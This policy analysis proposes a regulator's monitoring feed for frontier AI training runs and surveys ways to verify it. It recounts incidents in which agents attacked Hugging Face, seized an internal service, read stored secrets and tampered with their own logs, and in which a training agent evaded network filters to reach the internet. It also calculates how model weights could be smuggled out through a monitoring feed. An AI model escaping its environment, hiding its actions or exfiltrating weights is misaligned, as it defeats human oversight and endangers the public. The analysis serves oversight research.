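According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 9 July and recorded 17,600 actions, most of which failed. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. METR did not examine OpenAI's investigation, so OpenAI is the only source for who noticed what inside the company.

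It is unclear when any government learned of OpenAI's role. The company's report describes contacts with Hugging Face and with the maker of the store's software, but does not appear to give a date for telling officials. OpenAI's role was public by 21 July, ten days after the first break-in.

A feed could have shortened that delay at three points. The earliest was the alert of 27 June about an agent scanning the internal network. Staff connected the scanning to an evaluation of hacking ability. A regulator would have seen one alert among many, along with the staff's judgement that the run could continue, and would probably have accepted that judgement.

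On 5 July the evidence was much stronger. OpenAI's security staff had confirmed that agents had administrator control of an internal service, yet the company resumed its hacking evaluations two days later. If a regulator had learned of both the takeover and the decision to resume through a feed, it would have had several days to ask what had changed before the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Even a few questions might have helped, because OpenAI says the leaders responsible for its response did not then know about the agents' message board or understand its significance.

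The third opportunity would have come shortly before the break-in. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A regulator connected to that system might have known by about 10 July instead of 21 July. OpenAI made its estimate after studying the incident in detail, so the system might do less well on an unfamiliar problem. OpenAI also gives no figure for false alarms.

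Faster reporting would have helped less on 19 July, because the response to the alert was slow. Less than three hours after the alert, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. The first attempt to stop the runs came more than five hours after the alert.

METR also found that the agent transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those timestamps within the time and computing available, so METR had to estimate them. A regulator could not rely on such records to establish whether a developer had acted in time. Every event in a feed would therefore need a timestamp from the start.

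### The September 2026 training run

The incident of 20 September took place in a reinforcement learning run, after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. An agent had to find information about the author of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web, not the live internet. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network's filters and used it to send questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). After a test question worked, it sent 18 more.

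Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that this time OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. By OpenAI's own 30-minute standard for critical alarms, the run continued for about two hours too long.

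OpenAI later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It described the incident as much less severe than some earlier ones. Its account was public by 26 September, six days after the event, and there appears to be no public record that it notified a government earlier.

With a feed, a regulator could have found out within minutes instead of days. The feed alone would not have stopped the run any sooner. But if it had shown that a serious alert was open and the run was still active, an official could have noticed the missed deadline in time to call the company.

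Ordinary training metrics, such as the reward curve, would probably not have revealed the agent's behaviour. OpenAI says the reward signal correctly penalised it, but a single penalised attempt barely changes the average reward across a large run.

#### Safety cases for training

OpenAI also said in September that frontier training should require safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, including training, by arguing that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

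The September run shows how a safety case and a feed could work together. OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second held. The case also depended on the run being stopped after an alert, which did not happen in time. A regulator with the safety case could ask for a signal on each assumption: traffic leaving the environment, whether the monitors are working, and how long it takes to stop a run.

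This would let a feed's contents change with each run. It would also give the developer a lot of influence over what the regulator sees, because signals would exist only for assumptions the developer had written down. A short compulsory list would reduce that problem.

### A minimum useful set of signals

No regulator or company appears to have published such a list for training runs. Based on the incidents, it could have eight items, most with a rough counterpart in drilling.

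| Signal | When to send it | Nearest drilling reading |
|---|---|---|
| Status of each large run: its starting checkpoint, current stage, and whether it is active or paused | At every change | The operation under way on the rig |
| FLOP used so far, and the share used in reinforcement learning | Daily | Volume of mud or cement pumped |
| Results of checkpoint tests, with the conditions and any known faults in the tasks | After each round | Pressure tests of pipe, cement and BOP |
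| Traffic or weights leaving the permitted environment, and blocked attempts to get out | Successful attempts at once; blocked ones as a daily count | Difference between flow in and flow out |
| Rate and severity of cheating, probing and unauthorised communication | Daily | None |
| State of the isolation, the automatic stop and the protection of the weights | Continuously | BOP status |
| Which runs the monitors cover, which version they use, and any gaps | At every change | Calibration and other metadata |
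| Progress of each serious alert: when staff received it, what they decided, and whether the run stopped | At each stage | None |

The same list should apply to large evaluations of models still in development, since the July attack happened during such an evaluation. Identifying the model and the earlier runs that produced it would help. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of future incidents to establish which safeguards were active and whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour.

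All eight signals together would probably produce no more than a few megabytes of data a day. The list excludes loss, gradient size, ordinary reward and routine hardware faults because they would reveal a developer's methods but indicate little about danger. Loss on a common test text would be worth adding if governments adopted limits based on perplexity.

Whether to leave out raw reasoning and complete action logs is a harder question. Without them, a regulator depends on the developer to judge what deserves an alert, and OpenAI's staff misjudged the alert of 27 June. But the full material is enormous and commercially sensitive. OpenAI allowed only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning in METR's published report. A workable compromise would require developers to keep the logs and let officials examine a random sample, as well as anything connected with an alert. That would still take considerable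 effort. METR's three visits lasted six days in total and used about $400,000 worth of computing.

Outgoing traffic is the signal most like the clear physical readings from a well. A sealed environment should send nothing out, so anything that leaves needs an explanation, just as extra mud coming out of a well does. The sensor has to be at the outer boundary, because in July the agents had no direct connection and got out through a shared service that had one. As with a blowout preventer, a report that the automatic stop is ready proves little until somebody tests it. OpenAI's stop failed when it was needed, and regular drills might have exposed the fault earlier.

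Of these signals, the rate of misbehaviour has the weakest parallel in drilling, because nobody knows what rate of probing during training makes a later attack likely. For now, a regulator could only compare a run with the same developer's earlier runs and ask about any sharp rise. This comparison fails whenever the developer changes its detector, since a better one will find more misbehaviour in the same model. The developer would have to run both detectors on the same transcripts for a while so that officials could tell whether the model or the measurement had changed.

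## Making reported data hard to falsify

Every signal in a feed would come from systems the developer owns and can alter. The developer could send false readings, or accurate but incomplete ones, for example by leaving a cluster out of the feed or setting a detector to rarely raise an alarm. Most errors would probably be honest mistakes, such as a monitor that stopped working without anyone noticing, but they would mislead a regulator just as much.

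A regulator has three separate things to establish:

- whether the data is genuine and unaltered;
- whether it describes the run that the developer declared;
- whether the developer is also carrying out runs that it has not declared.

A chip can send a genuine reading from the wrong run, and even a perfect record of the declared run will not reveal a second cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared runs into accounting for all the work done in known data centres and looking for unreported ones.

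### Shavit's design

Much of the later research builds on a design that Shavit published in 2023. It works in five steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if anything in the copied data changes. The chip stores the hash or sends it, signed, to a server that the regulator trusts.
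2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the run's settings, the training data in the order the model saw it, and regular checkpoints. The regulator receives only hashes of these files.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from the developer's stock. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and the transcript of the training that led to them. The regulator repeats a few short stretches of that training to see whether the transcript is true.
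5. Governments keep a register of who owns each chip, starting at the factory, so that a developer cannot train on chips that inspectors don't know about.

The firmware copies the weights at random times so that a developer can't put false weights into memory just before a copy. Nobody can work out the weights from a hash, but anyone who later receives the weights can confirm that they match it. The repeated training would take place on a "trusted cluster", a small group of isolated chips that both sides have checked, so the regulator's staff would never see the developer's data.

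To test a stretch of training, the regulator starts from a saved checkpoint, repeats the next k updates and compares the resulting weights W′ with the developer's next checkpoint W. The transcript passes if

‖W − W′‖ < ε,

where the left side is the distance between the two sets of weights and ε is a small tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because tiny differences in how chips round numbers make even two honest runs drift apart.

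#### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors do not have to visit every chip, because a large run leaves traces on many of them. If the forbidden run lasts as long as the inspection period, Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect simplifies to

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × (1 − e^(−fT))),

where p is the desired chance of catching the run, q is the share of the developer's chips that it used, f is the number of copies each chip makes per day, and T is the length of the period in days. Shavit assumes that a chip copies its weights once every ten days on average (f = 0.1), that inspectors work in 30-day periods and that they want a 90% chance of success.

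If a developer has 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 38,600 of them, or 39%, for 30 days. Each chip in the run has a 95% chance of making at least one copy in that time, so a chip chosen at random from the 100,000 has a 37% chance of exposing the run. Inspecting six gives a 94% chance that at least one exposes it.

| Size of the forbidden run | Chips to inspect per month, from a stock of 100,000 | From a stock of 10 million |
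|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 6 | 627 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 62 | 6,280 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 627 | about 62,800 |

The sizes in the table count only the computing done after the run passes the legal threshold, since weights copied before that point do not prove a violation. The calculation also assumes chips run at full speed. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, the same run would occupy two and a half times as many chips and be easier to find.

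Shavit estimated that a worldwide system able to detect training runs of 10^25 FLOP would need about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. A national regulator that monitored a few companies for much larger runs would need only a handful.

The burden on the developer could be heavier. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some chip would pause to copy its weights about every nine seconds. Chips in a training run work in step, so the others might have to wait. The run would lose about 1% of its time if each pause lasted a tenth of a second, and 23% if each lasted two seconds. Shavit thought companies would accept a 1% loss much more readily than a 20% loss.

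#### What the design left unsolved

The hardest problem is detecting a forged training transcript. By 2023, researchers had fooled early versions of the check that reruns parts of the training. A developer that hid a forbidden run would also know the true transcript and might be willing to spend more computing on the forgery than on the original run. Shavit suggested making developers submit hashes of their settings and training data before a run starts, when they cannot yet know what weights it will produce. But he saw no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts supply much of the data. That gap matters more now than in 2023 because developers rely much more on reinforcement learning.

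The firmware also could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, so some chips would have to be exempt. The system could then guarantee only that no forbidden run took place on the chips that were not exempt. Hundreds of thousands of chips already in use lacked some of the necessary security features.

Nobody appears to have built the complete system. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for it was "not available yet", and in 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described cryptographic proof of training as a research problem. Researchers have built or tested separate parts, including signed training records, electrical probes and network monitors.

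### Attestation and signed counters

Attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer places in the chip. When the chip starts up, it computes a hash of its firmware. A verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign the number and the hash together. The manufacturer's certificate lets the verifier confirm that the key belongs to a real chip of that type. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an earlier response as a new one.

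A chip could protect a stream of readings in a similar way. Each message would contain the chip's identity, a serial number n, the time, the reading and the hash of the previous message:

mₙ = (chip, n, time, reading, hₙ₋₁), with hₙ = hash(mₙ).

The chip would sign and number each reading, so a missing number would reveal a deletion. Each hash would also depend on the one before it, so changing an old reading would change its hash and every later one. A regulator could therefore receive a single hash each hour, a few dozen bytes, and still detect any later change to the full record.

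Current AI chips have only some of the features needed to make reported data hard to falsify. Cloud companies already sell attestation to customers who want to know that a rented machine is running the right software. Nvidia's H100, for example, can sign a statement about its firmware. But Kimpson and colleagues note that tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's counters, and attested firmware to monitor them, do not yet exist. The H100's full confidential mode switches off its performance counters because they might leak information about a customer's work.

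Commercial attestation also addresses an easier problem than a regulator would face. A cloud customer wants protection from a machine's other users and perhaps its operator, while a regulator would have to guard against the chip's owner, who can take the chip apart in private. Shavit accepted that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, and relied on inspectors to find the damage. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the gap between today's attestation and a version that could withstand a hostile government with physical access is "substantial but is narrowing". One proposal puts the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate processor that would count FLOP and record hashes of the training data.

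All these methods require trust in the manufacturer, which designs the chip, issues its keys and approves its firmware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found that no single way of checking a chip's design and production is sufficient against a highly capable attacker. A weakness built into the silicon cannot be repaired after delivery. An American regulator would probably trust an American chipmaker more than a rival government would. But Google trains models on chips it designs, so it would be both the manufacturer and the company under supervision. Publishing chip designs would help, because outsiders could examine them for hidden weaknesses. In 2023 Shavit reported that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to adopt an open design, Caliptra, for the part of a chip that protects its identity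 and firmware.

Developers can also sign records of a whole run. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements about a model's data, code, settings, hardware, and start and end times. A hash ties them to the finished model file, so nobody can attach them to a different model. The signature shows only who made the statement, so a developer can still sign a false one. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that partly avoids this problem. The engineer submits the model, data and settings to a platform, which runs the training and records the hashes itself. The regulator then has to trust whoever operates the platform, which for a frontier run would most likely be the developer.

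### Measurements the developer does not control

A regulator can avoid trusting the chip by installing its own instruments or rerunning some of the computation. These methods mainly help to check what the computers were doing, and are much less useful for checking what the developer reports about the model's behaviour.

#### Power

A power meter on the building's supply may be able to detect the rhythm of training. At each step the chips calculate, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. This cycle repeats about once a second. Serving customers produces no such regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times. The frequency of the training cycle drifts when a chip overheats or a connection slows down, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a program that tracks it.

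In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, far more than an ordinary utility meter. The best disguise tested hid training from up to 73% of five-minute checks, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, that disguise increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. A developer would have much less reason to hide a frontier run if doing so doubled or tripled its cost.

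These results are promising, but the power data was entirely simulated, and other equipment with a similar cycle could trigger a false alarm. The method is also better suited to sites where the developer claims to be doing no large training, because a declared frontier run would produce the same power pattern anyway.

Kimpson's probe, which compares the current going into a single chip with recordings of permitted work, can check more specific declarations. It relies on the recordings including every permitted task and no training. If they leave out a permitted task, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the chip performs it, and the verifier soon notices. Including training in the recordings is worse, because the monitor then misses training and nothing alerts the verifier. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions and then test the monitor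 with known training. In his tests, a working monitor flagged all of the known training, while one built from a badly assembled set of recordings flagged 0.17%. The known training should also resemble whatever the developer might hide, since some faulty monitors still caught the obvious cases.

#### Network traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each device would compute a hash of every message going in or out and send the hashes to the regulator, while the developer kept the messages. Later, the regulator would choose some hashes at random, and the developer would have to supply the matching messages to an isolated facility, which would repeat the computation and check the answers.

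If a fraction m of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − m)^k.

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks give the regulator a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed does not depend on the number of records, so a busy data centre needs no more checks than a quiet one.

The design also lets the developer see exactly what the regulator receives, because passive optical splitters copy the light in the cable that carries the hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. The researchers think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but so far they have published only a design. It concentrates on data centres that serve customers. The device would not prevent a secret run inside the building, but it should make the results hard to send out over the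 monitored cables. Guards or cameras would have to ensure that nobody carried the results out or installed another connection.

#### Repeating part of the training

Recomputation is the most direct way to check that a transcript describes the declared run, but it can take a lot of computing. Suppose a developer divides a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 stretches and falsifies 1% of them. A regulator who repeats 230 randomly chosen stretches has a 90% chance of picking at least one false one. That takes 2.3% of the original computing, or 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the European threshold for an entire model. A trusted cluster of 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation would take 33 days.

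Shorter stretches of training take less time to repeat. If the run were divided into 100,000 stretches, 230 checks would take about three days. But the developer must save a checkpoint at the start of every stretch. For a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, the weights alone would fill 81 petabytes instead of 8. A regulator could reduce both the repeated training and the storage by looking only for large falsehoods, or by repeating training only when other evidence looked suspicious.

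Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the regulator would have to reproduce the model's attempts as well as the weight updates. An attempt may depend on chance and on how outside software responded at the time. A developer could record the attempts and let the regulator repeat only the updates. Repeating the updates would confirm how the model learned from the recorded attempts, but not that those attempts happened.

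Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues use timed calculations to judge how busy a chip is. The same calculations could help show that chips the developer describes as idle really are available. They are difficult to pass to another machine in time, and the verifier can check the answers with little computation, but the test still runs on the developer's own hardware.

### MIRI's interconnect prototype

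In July 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches catastrophic risks from AI, published a small working example of network monitoring. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested whether limiting traffic between machines could prevent a developer from training models while still allowing it to serve customers.

The set-up had two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, joined by a 100-gigabit connection. A small program on each machine reported the amount of traffic every 15 seconds. The researchers trained two language models across both machines, then used finished models to produce text, images and video. They also tried a training method in which the machines exchange results only once every 500 steps.

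| Work | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| Training with rare exchanges | Mostly none, with bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |
| Producing images | Up to about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Producing text | About 10 kilobytes per second |

A limit of 1 megabyte per second separated both kinds of training from normal use of the finished models. The main exception was when a machine first loaded a model, which briefly exceeded the limit. A regulator could allow for this by announcing a loading period or by having the model pass through a server the regulator trusts.

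The limit is less secure against training with rare exchanges than the table suggests. That method cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. If the network enforced the limit instead of only raising an alarm, an ordinary run would need about four months to exchange its data, but a run with rare exchanges would need only about 28 hours. There is also little room for legitimate work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin set a second alarm at 2 gigabytes in an hour, which image generation would trigger if it stayed at its peak of 700 kilobytes per second. A commercial service handles far more requests than their test did.

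The prototype's most serious weakness is that the developer runs the monitoring software on its own machines. The researchers call this version "trivially spoofable". They suggest that hardware attestation could make the reports harder to fake, but did not build it. They also did not test reinforcement learning, which may produce much less of the heavy traffic that the limit catches.

Even so, the experiment shows that the basic measurement requires few resources, and the researchers estimate that an engineering team could install simple monitors in only a few weeks. A regulator could use them to check a promise not to train, for instance when a developer says it has paused pretraining and is using the cluster only to serve customers. During a permitted run, the monitors would show little beyond heavy traffic.

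### Looking for undeclared runs

In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues reviewed less technical ways of checking what companies report. Some are meant to check the size of a declared run, and others to find runs that a company has kept secret.

| Method | What officials would use | Declared or undeclared runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing estimates | FLOP calculated from the hardware, from the model's design and perhaps from energy use | Declared | The developer supplies most of the figures |
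| Cloud records | The provider's data on the customer's chips and traffic | Declared | The provider and the developer may be the same company |
| Customer identification | Providers' checks on large customers, similar to banks' checks against money laundering | Undeclared | Most data centres are outside Europe |
| Map of large clusters | Company announcements, chip sales, satellite images and energy use | Undeclared | A cluster's location does not show how the owner uses it |
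| Model performance | Test scores, from which officials estimate the computing behind a model | Both | Better training methods can produce the same scores |
| Whistleblowers | Confidential reports from employees | Both | Somebody must know about the breach and be willing to report it |

Comparing estimates is the easiest method to introduce, because the European Commission can already request the necessary documents. It mainly catches large errors. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as implausible. If a company used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 0.9 × 10^25, its reported figure would fall below the European threshold, but the gap between its figures would look like ordinary uncertainty. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates cannot detect a company that falsifies all its figures consistently.

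Cloud records are more independent, but the Commission may have difficulty obtaining them, since about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers to confirm the figures. An honest company might welcome this as an easy way to prove its case. If a dishonest company declined, though, the regulator could not conclude much from the refusal unless most other companies had agreed.

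Officials can check a model's performance without any data from the developer's computers. They can test the finished model, compare its scores with those of models whose training compute they know, and investigate if it performs far better than its declared size would suggest. But this works only after training, when the model is available to test, so it would miss an undeclared model kept inside the company.

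#### Accounting for known clusters

In a known data centre, a regulator can check for undeclared computing by estimating the total work the chips performed, subtracting the declared jobs and asking about the remainder. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the regulator knows utilisation only to within a tenth of its true value, its estimate could be wrong by 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in either direction. That error could conceal three training runs at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though not a single run of 10^26.

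Better measurements might not solve this. The tightest limit that Kimpson and colleagues reached was 5.9% of an A100 chip's capacity. If the same limit held for the larger cluster, 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP of computing could still be hidden over the 90 days. Accounting is therefore much better suited to ruling out hidden frontier runs than to enforcing a threshold many times smaller than those runs.

#### Finding unknown clusters

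With a list of large clusters, the regulator would know where to look, but the size threshold has to be low enough to include any cluster capable of the runs the list is meant to catch. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak of more than 10^20 FLOP per second, equivalent to 100,000 chips at 10^15 FLOP per second each. A cluster half that size would not have been reportable, yet at 40% utilisation it could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 58 days.

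Records of chip sales could partly fill the gap. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips of the necessary quality, according to Shavit, so governments could record chips where they are made and track them to their owners. Few companies buy tens of thousands of these chips. The records become less reliable when owners resell chips or move them abroad, and an American or European regulator would need other governments' help to keep them accurate.

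### Whether weaker evidence is enough

One objection to requiring these methods is that strong verification isn't ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined opponent could get around both chip-based security and external devices until much more research is done. Some methods would need new chips, trusted clusters or access to a developer's most valuable secrets. A regulator that demanded them now would impose a heavy burden and might still receive false data. Citing the history of arms control, Shavit also warns that the strictest possible checks can make parties less willing to comply.

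Supporters of earlier regulation can reply that these standards come from a different problem. Baker and colleagues want methods that work even against a government determined to hide its activities. A company would find it harder to hide its activities from a regulator in its own country, because officials can demand its documents, question its staff and send auditors, and courts can punish it for lying. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency can bring up to five years in prison. An executive who has to personally certify a feed has a strong reason to make sure it is accurate.

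Falsification would also be difficult to keep secret. Engineers maintain the monitoring software, order the chips and watch the runs, and several would probably notice if the reported figures did not match their work. If 50 people knew, and each independently had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did so that year. Assuming independence makes this estimate optimistic, because colleagues who share strong loyalty or a fear of retaliation may all stay silent. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effect depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

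Penalties have to be large enough to make up for uncertain detection. Under the European rules, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. If the company has a 50% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most €300 million. A company that expected to earn billions by finishing a model first might accept that risk, so fines alone may not deter the richest developers.

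On balance the reply is convincing for national regulation, provided that the regulator tests the feed rather than assuming it is true. The regulator could begin with existing methods: its own power meters at the largest sites, hashes of the developer's records, comparisons with cloud providers' data, and protection for whistleblowers. It could add attested counters as chips begin to support them. An agreement between rival governments would need much stronger guarantees, because neither could rely on the other's courts or employees.

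Weaker evidence works least well for the signals that matter most to safety. A power meter cannot confirm how often a model tried to leave its test environment, or whether staff dismissed an alert too quickly. Officials would have to run their own detector over a sample of the developer's logs, which helps only if the logs are complete and unaltered. The model, as well as the developer, may try to alter them. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own logs in July 2026. Because a hash taken after an incident cannot show what the log contained beforehand, the regulator should receive hashes of the logs at least every hour from the start of a run and store them where neither the developer nor the model can change them.

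## The monitoring link and its cyber security

The monitoring link carries readings from the developer's cluster to someone who can use them, and it creates risks for both sides. An intruder might use the link to get into the cluster or to take secrets out, and the regulator would hold records that other people want to steal. Nobody appears to have built such a link between an AI developer and a government, but power stations, factories and banks have used its main parts for years.

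### How the data would travel

Collectors, which are programs or devices, would first gather readings from chips, power meters and monitoring software. A cluster of 100,000 chips might need thousands of them. Each collector should be able to read data but not give commands. This takes some care, because software that reads a chip can often change its settings too. For example, Nvidia's standard tool for checking a chip's power draw can also change its power limit if the user has administrator rights.

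The collectors pass their readings to a filter, which averages and rounds them to produce the data that the developer and the regulator have agreed on. The filter also discards any message in the wrong format. For example, if a power reading must be a whole number of megawatts between 0 and 200, the filter rejects anything else. Both sides depend on the filter, so it should be a short program that each can inspect.

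Filtering makes it harder to use signatures to protect readings from alteration. If each chip signs its own reading and the filter averages 100,000 of them, none of the signatures matches the average. The filter can sign the average, and the developer can keep the signed originals so that officials can later recalculate a sample of the averages.

The filtered data leaves through a one-way gateway, also called a data diode. This is usually an optical fibre with a light source at the cluster's end and only a light detector at the other, so nothing can travel back along it, whatever the software does. Because the receiver can't request lost messages, the sender has to send everything more than once or add spare data to fill small gaps. The regulator also can't send in the random number that attestation needs. The developer could instead bring one in through its own network from a public source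 that publishes a new number every minute or so.

Encryption protects the data on its way to the store. The developer should record each message before encryption, because it could not tell from the encrypted version whether the message contained power readings or pieces of its own model.

Finally, the data reaches a store, where officials or their software read it. BSEE's arrangement for offshore wells, in which outsiders log in to the operator's store, can work with a one-way gateway if the store is outside the gateway. The cluster sends data out to the store, and officials query the store without connecting to the cluster. In its 2017 guidance, BSEE told operators to protect two-way connections to control systems from interception and exploitation, but a cluster that only sends data has no such connection on this link.

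The link has five main exposures:

| Exposure | Main defences | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder enters the cluster through the link | One-way gateway; collectors that can only read | Infected updates or equipment; misuse by maintenance staff |
| Weights or trade secrets leave through the feed | Filter; low limit on the data rate | Theft of small secrets; theft through other connections |
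| Somebody steals the regulator's records | Aggregation; encryption; short retention | Theft by an intruder who logs in as an official or stays for months |
| Somebody sends false readings | Signing; separate sensors | Deception of the sensor itself; use of a stolen signing key |
| The feed stops | A second route; rules for lost contact | Confusion over whether the cause was a fault, an attack or the developer |

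### Remote access to offshore rigs

Monitoring systems attract attackers because they connect to many other machines. In 2020, attackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-monitoring product from the company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the attackers broke into nine federal agencies. A compulsory collector in every frontier cluster would give attackers a similar opportunity, since one bad update could reach every developer.

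The offshore industry has faced this problem since it began connecting rigs to the shore. Engineers designed the control systems for critical equipment to work for years in harsh conditions, tested them thoroughly and then left them alone. These systems were not designed for outside connections, so the National Academies committee warned in 2016 that the spread of remote monitoring would probably put them at risk. Some newer systems only let staff onshore view a technician's screens. Others let them update the software or, if the operator enables it, control the equipment completely. The second kind of connection is far more dangerous, though both may start out as a way to monitor equipment.

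Six years later, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gave a stronger warning. More than 1,600 offshore facilities faced "significant and increasing" risks of cyberattack, according to its report *Offshore Oil and Gas* (2022). Companies had added more remote access and monitoring since the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, and control systems that were once largely isolated were now often connected to office networks and the internet. An attack could therefore begin on an ordinary business computer and spread to the machinery. Officials told GAO that the effects could resemble those of Deepwater Horizon. GAO's examples of actual attacks, however, came mostly from pipelines, power grids and office computers on land.

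BSEE has responded slowly. It began work on cyber security in 2015 and again in 2020, but neither effort achieved much. In 2022 it started again and hired a specialist, then decided to pause the work until the specialist had learned enough about the subject. GAO recommended that BSEE "immediately" develop and carry out a strategy.

BSEE had completed a strategy by April 2024 and was starting to hire a manager for the programme. According to GAO, by February 2026 BSEE had finished the job description, begun a plan for communicating during a cyber incident and drafted a new rule. BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* describes the rule as covering the cyber security of all technology that controls offshore energy equipment. BSEE expected to propose it in summer 2026 and to make further proposals in the autumn. GAO still listed its recommendation as open in late August, almost four years after making it.

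The offshore monitoring duty has required companies to send well data ashore since 2019, but the rule on protecting control systems is still unfinished. An AI regulator could avoid this gap by requiring companies to meet a security standard before they send any monitoring data from a cluster.

A one-way gateway would block attacks that arrive over the link, but people can still carry malware past it. In 2018, the equipment maker Schneider Electric warned that some of its monitoring devices for solar power had shipped with USB drives that a supplier had contaminated with malware. Developers would need to test each collector update on an isolated machine before installing it, and should be free to refuse any that fails.

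### How much could leak through the feed

A one-way gateway does not stop data from leaving, since that is its purpose. Anyone who controlled the readings, whether an intruder, an employee or the model itself, could replace them with pieces of the weights. An accomplice with access to the regulator's store could then collect the pieces. The time this takes is

t = 8 × S / r,

where S is the size of the stolen file in bytes and r is the feed's rate in bits per second.

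If each of 100,000 chips sends twenty 8-byte readings a second, the feed carries 16 million bytes, or 128 megabits, per second. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each fills 1 terabyte. Sending it at that speed would take about 17 hours, while sending it over a summary feed of 1 kilobit per second would take about 250 years.

| Feed | Data rate | Time to carry 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
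| Twenty readings a second from each chip | 128 megabits per second | 17 hours |
| The same, with weights hidden in 4 of each reading's 64 bits | 8 megabits per second | 12 days |
| One reading a minute from each chip | 107 kilobits per second | 2.4 years |
| Summary of the whole cluster | 1 kilobit per second | 250 years |

The hidden version is the more realistic threat, because a regulator would notice if every power reading turned into nonsense. The last few digits of a precise measurement look random anyway, so an attacker could change only those and still copy the model eight times during a 100-day run.

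These times assume that the attacker uses all the available capacity continuously, which would be hard to do unnoticed. But the attacker could compress the weights first. Developers often shrink finished models from 16 bits per weight to 4 with only a modest loss of quality, which would cut every time in the table to a quarter. The detailed feed could then carry the model in just over four hours, while the summary feed would still need more than 60 years.

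A regulator could use the same formula to set a limit. If no more than 1% of a 1-terabyte model may leak during a 100-day run, the feed can carry at most about 9 kilobits per second. Essential signals totaling 5 megabytes a day average less than half a kilobit per second, well within the limit. The gateway should enforce the limit in hardware, because an intruder could change a limit set in software.

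A low data rate does much less to protect small secrets. At 1 kilobit per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a second to send, and a 3,000-character description of a new training method takes 24 seconds. A strict filter makes this kind of leak harder, since the attacker has to disguise the secret as plausible numbers, but it can't prevent it as long as the numbers vary.

#### Detail and exposure

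Reducing the data to a summary also removes information that a regulator might need. If 100 chips out of 100,000 switch to undeclared work, the cluster's average power changes by at most about 0.1%, which is too little to notice. Readings from each chip might reveal the change, but they would also reveal how the developer divides its model across the cluster, and a link that could carry them would have enough capacity for someone to steal the model through it.

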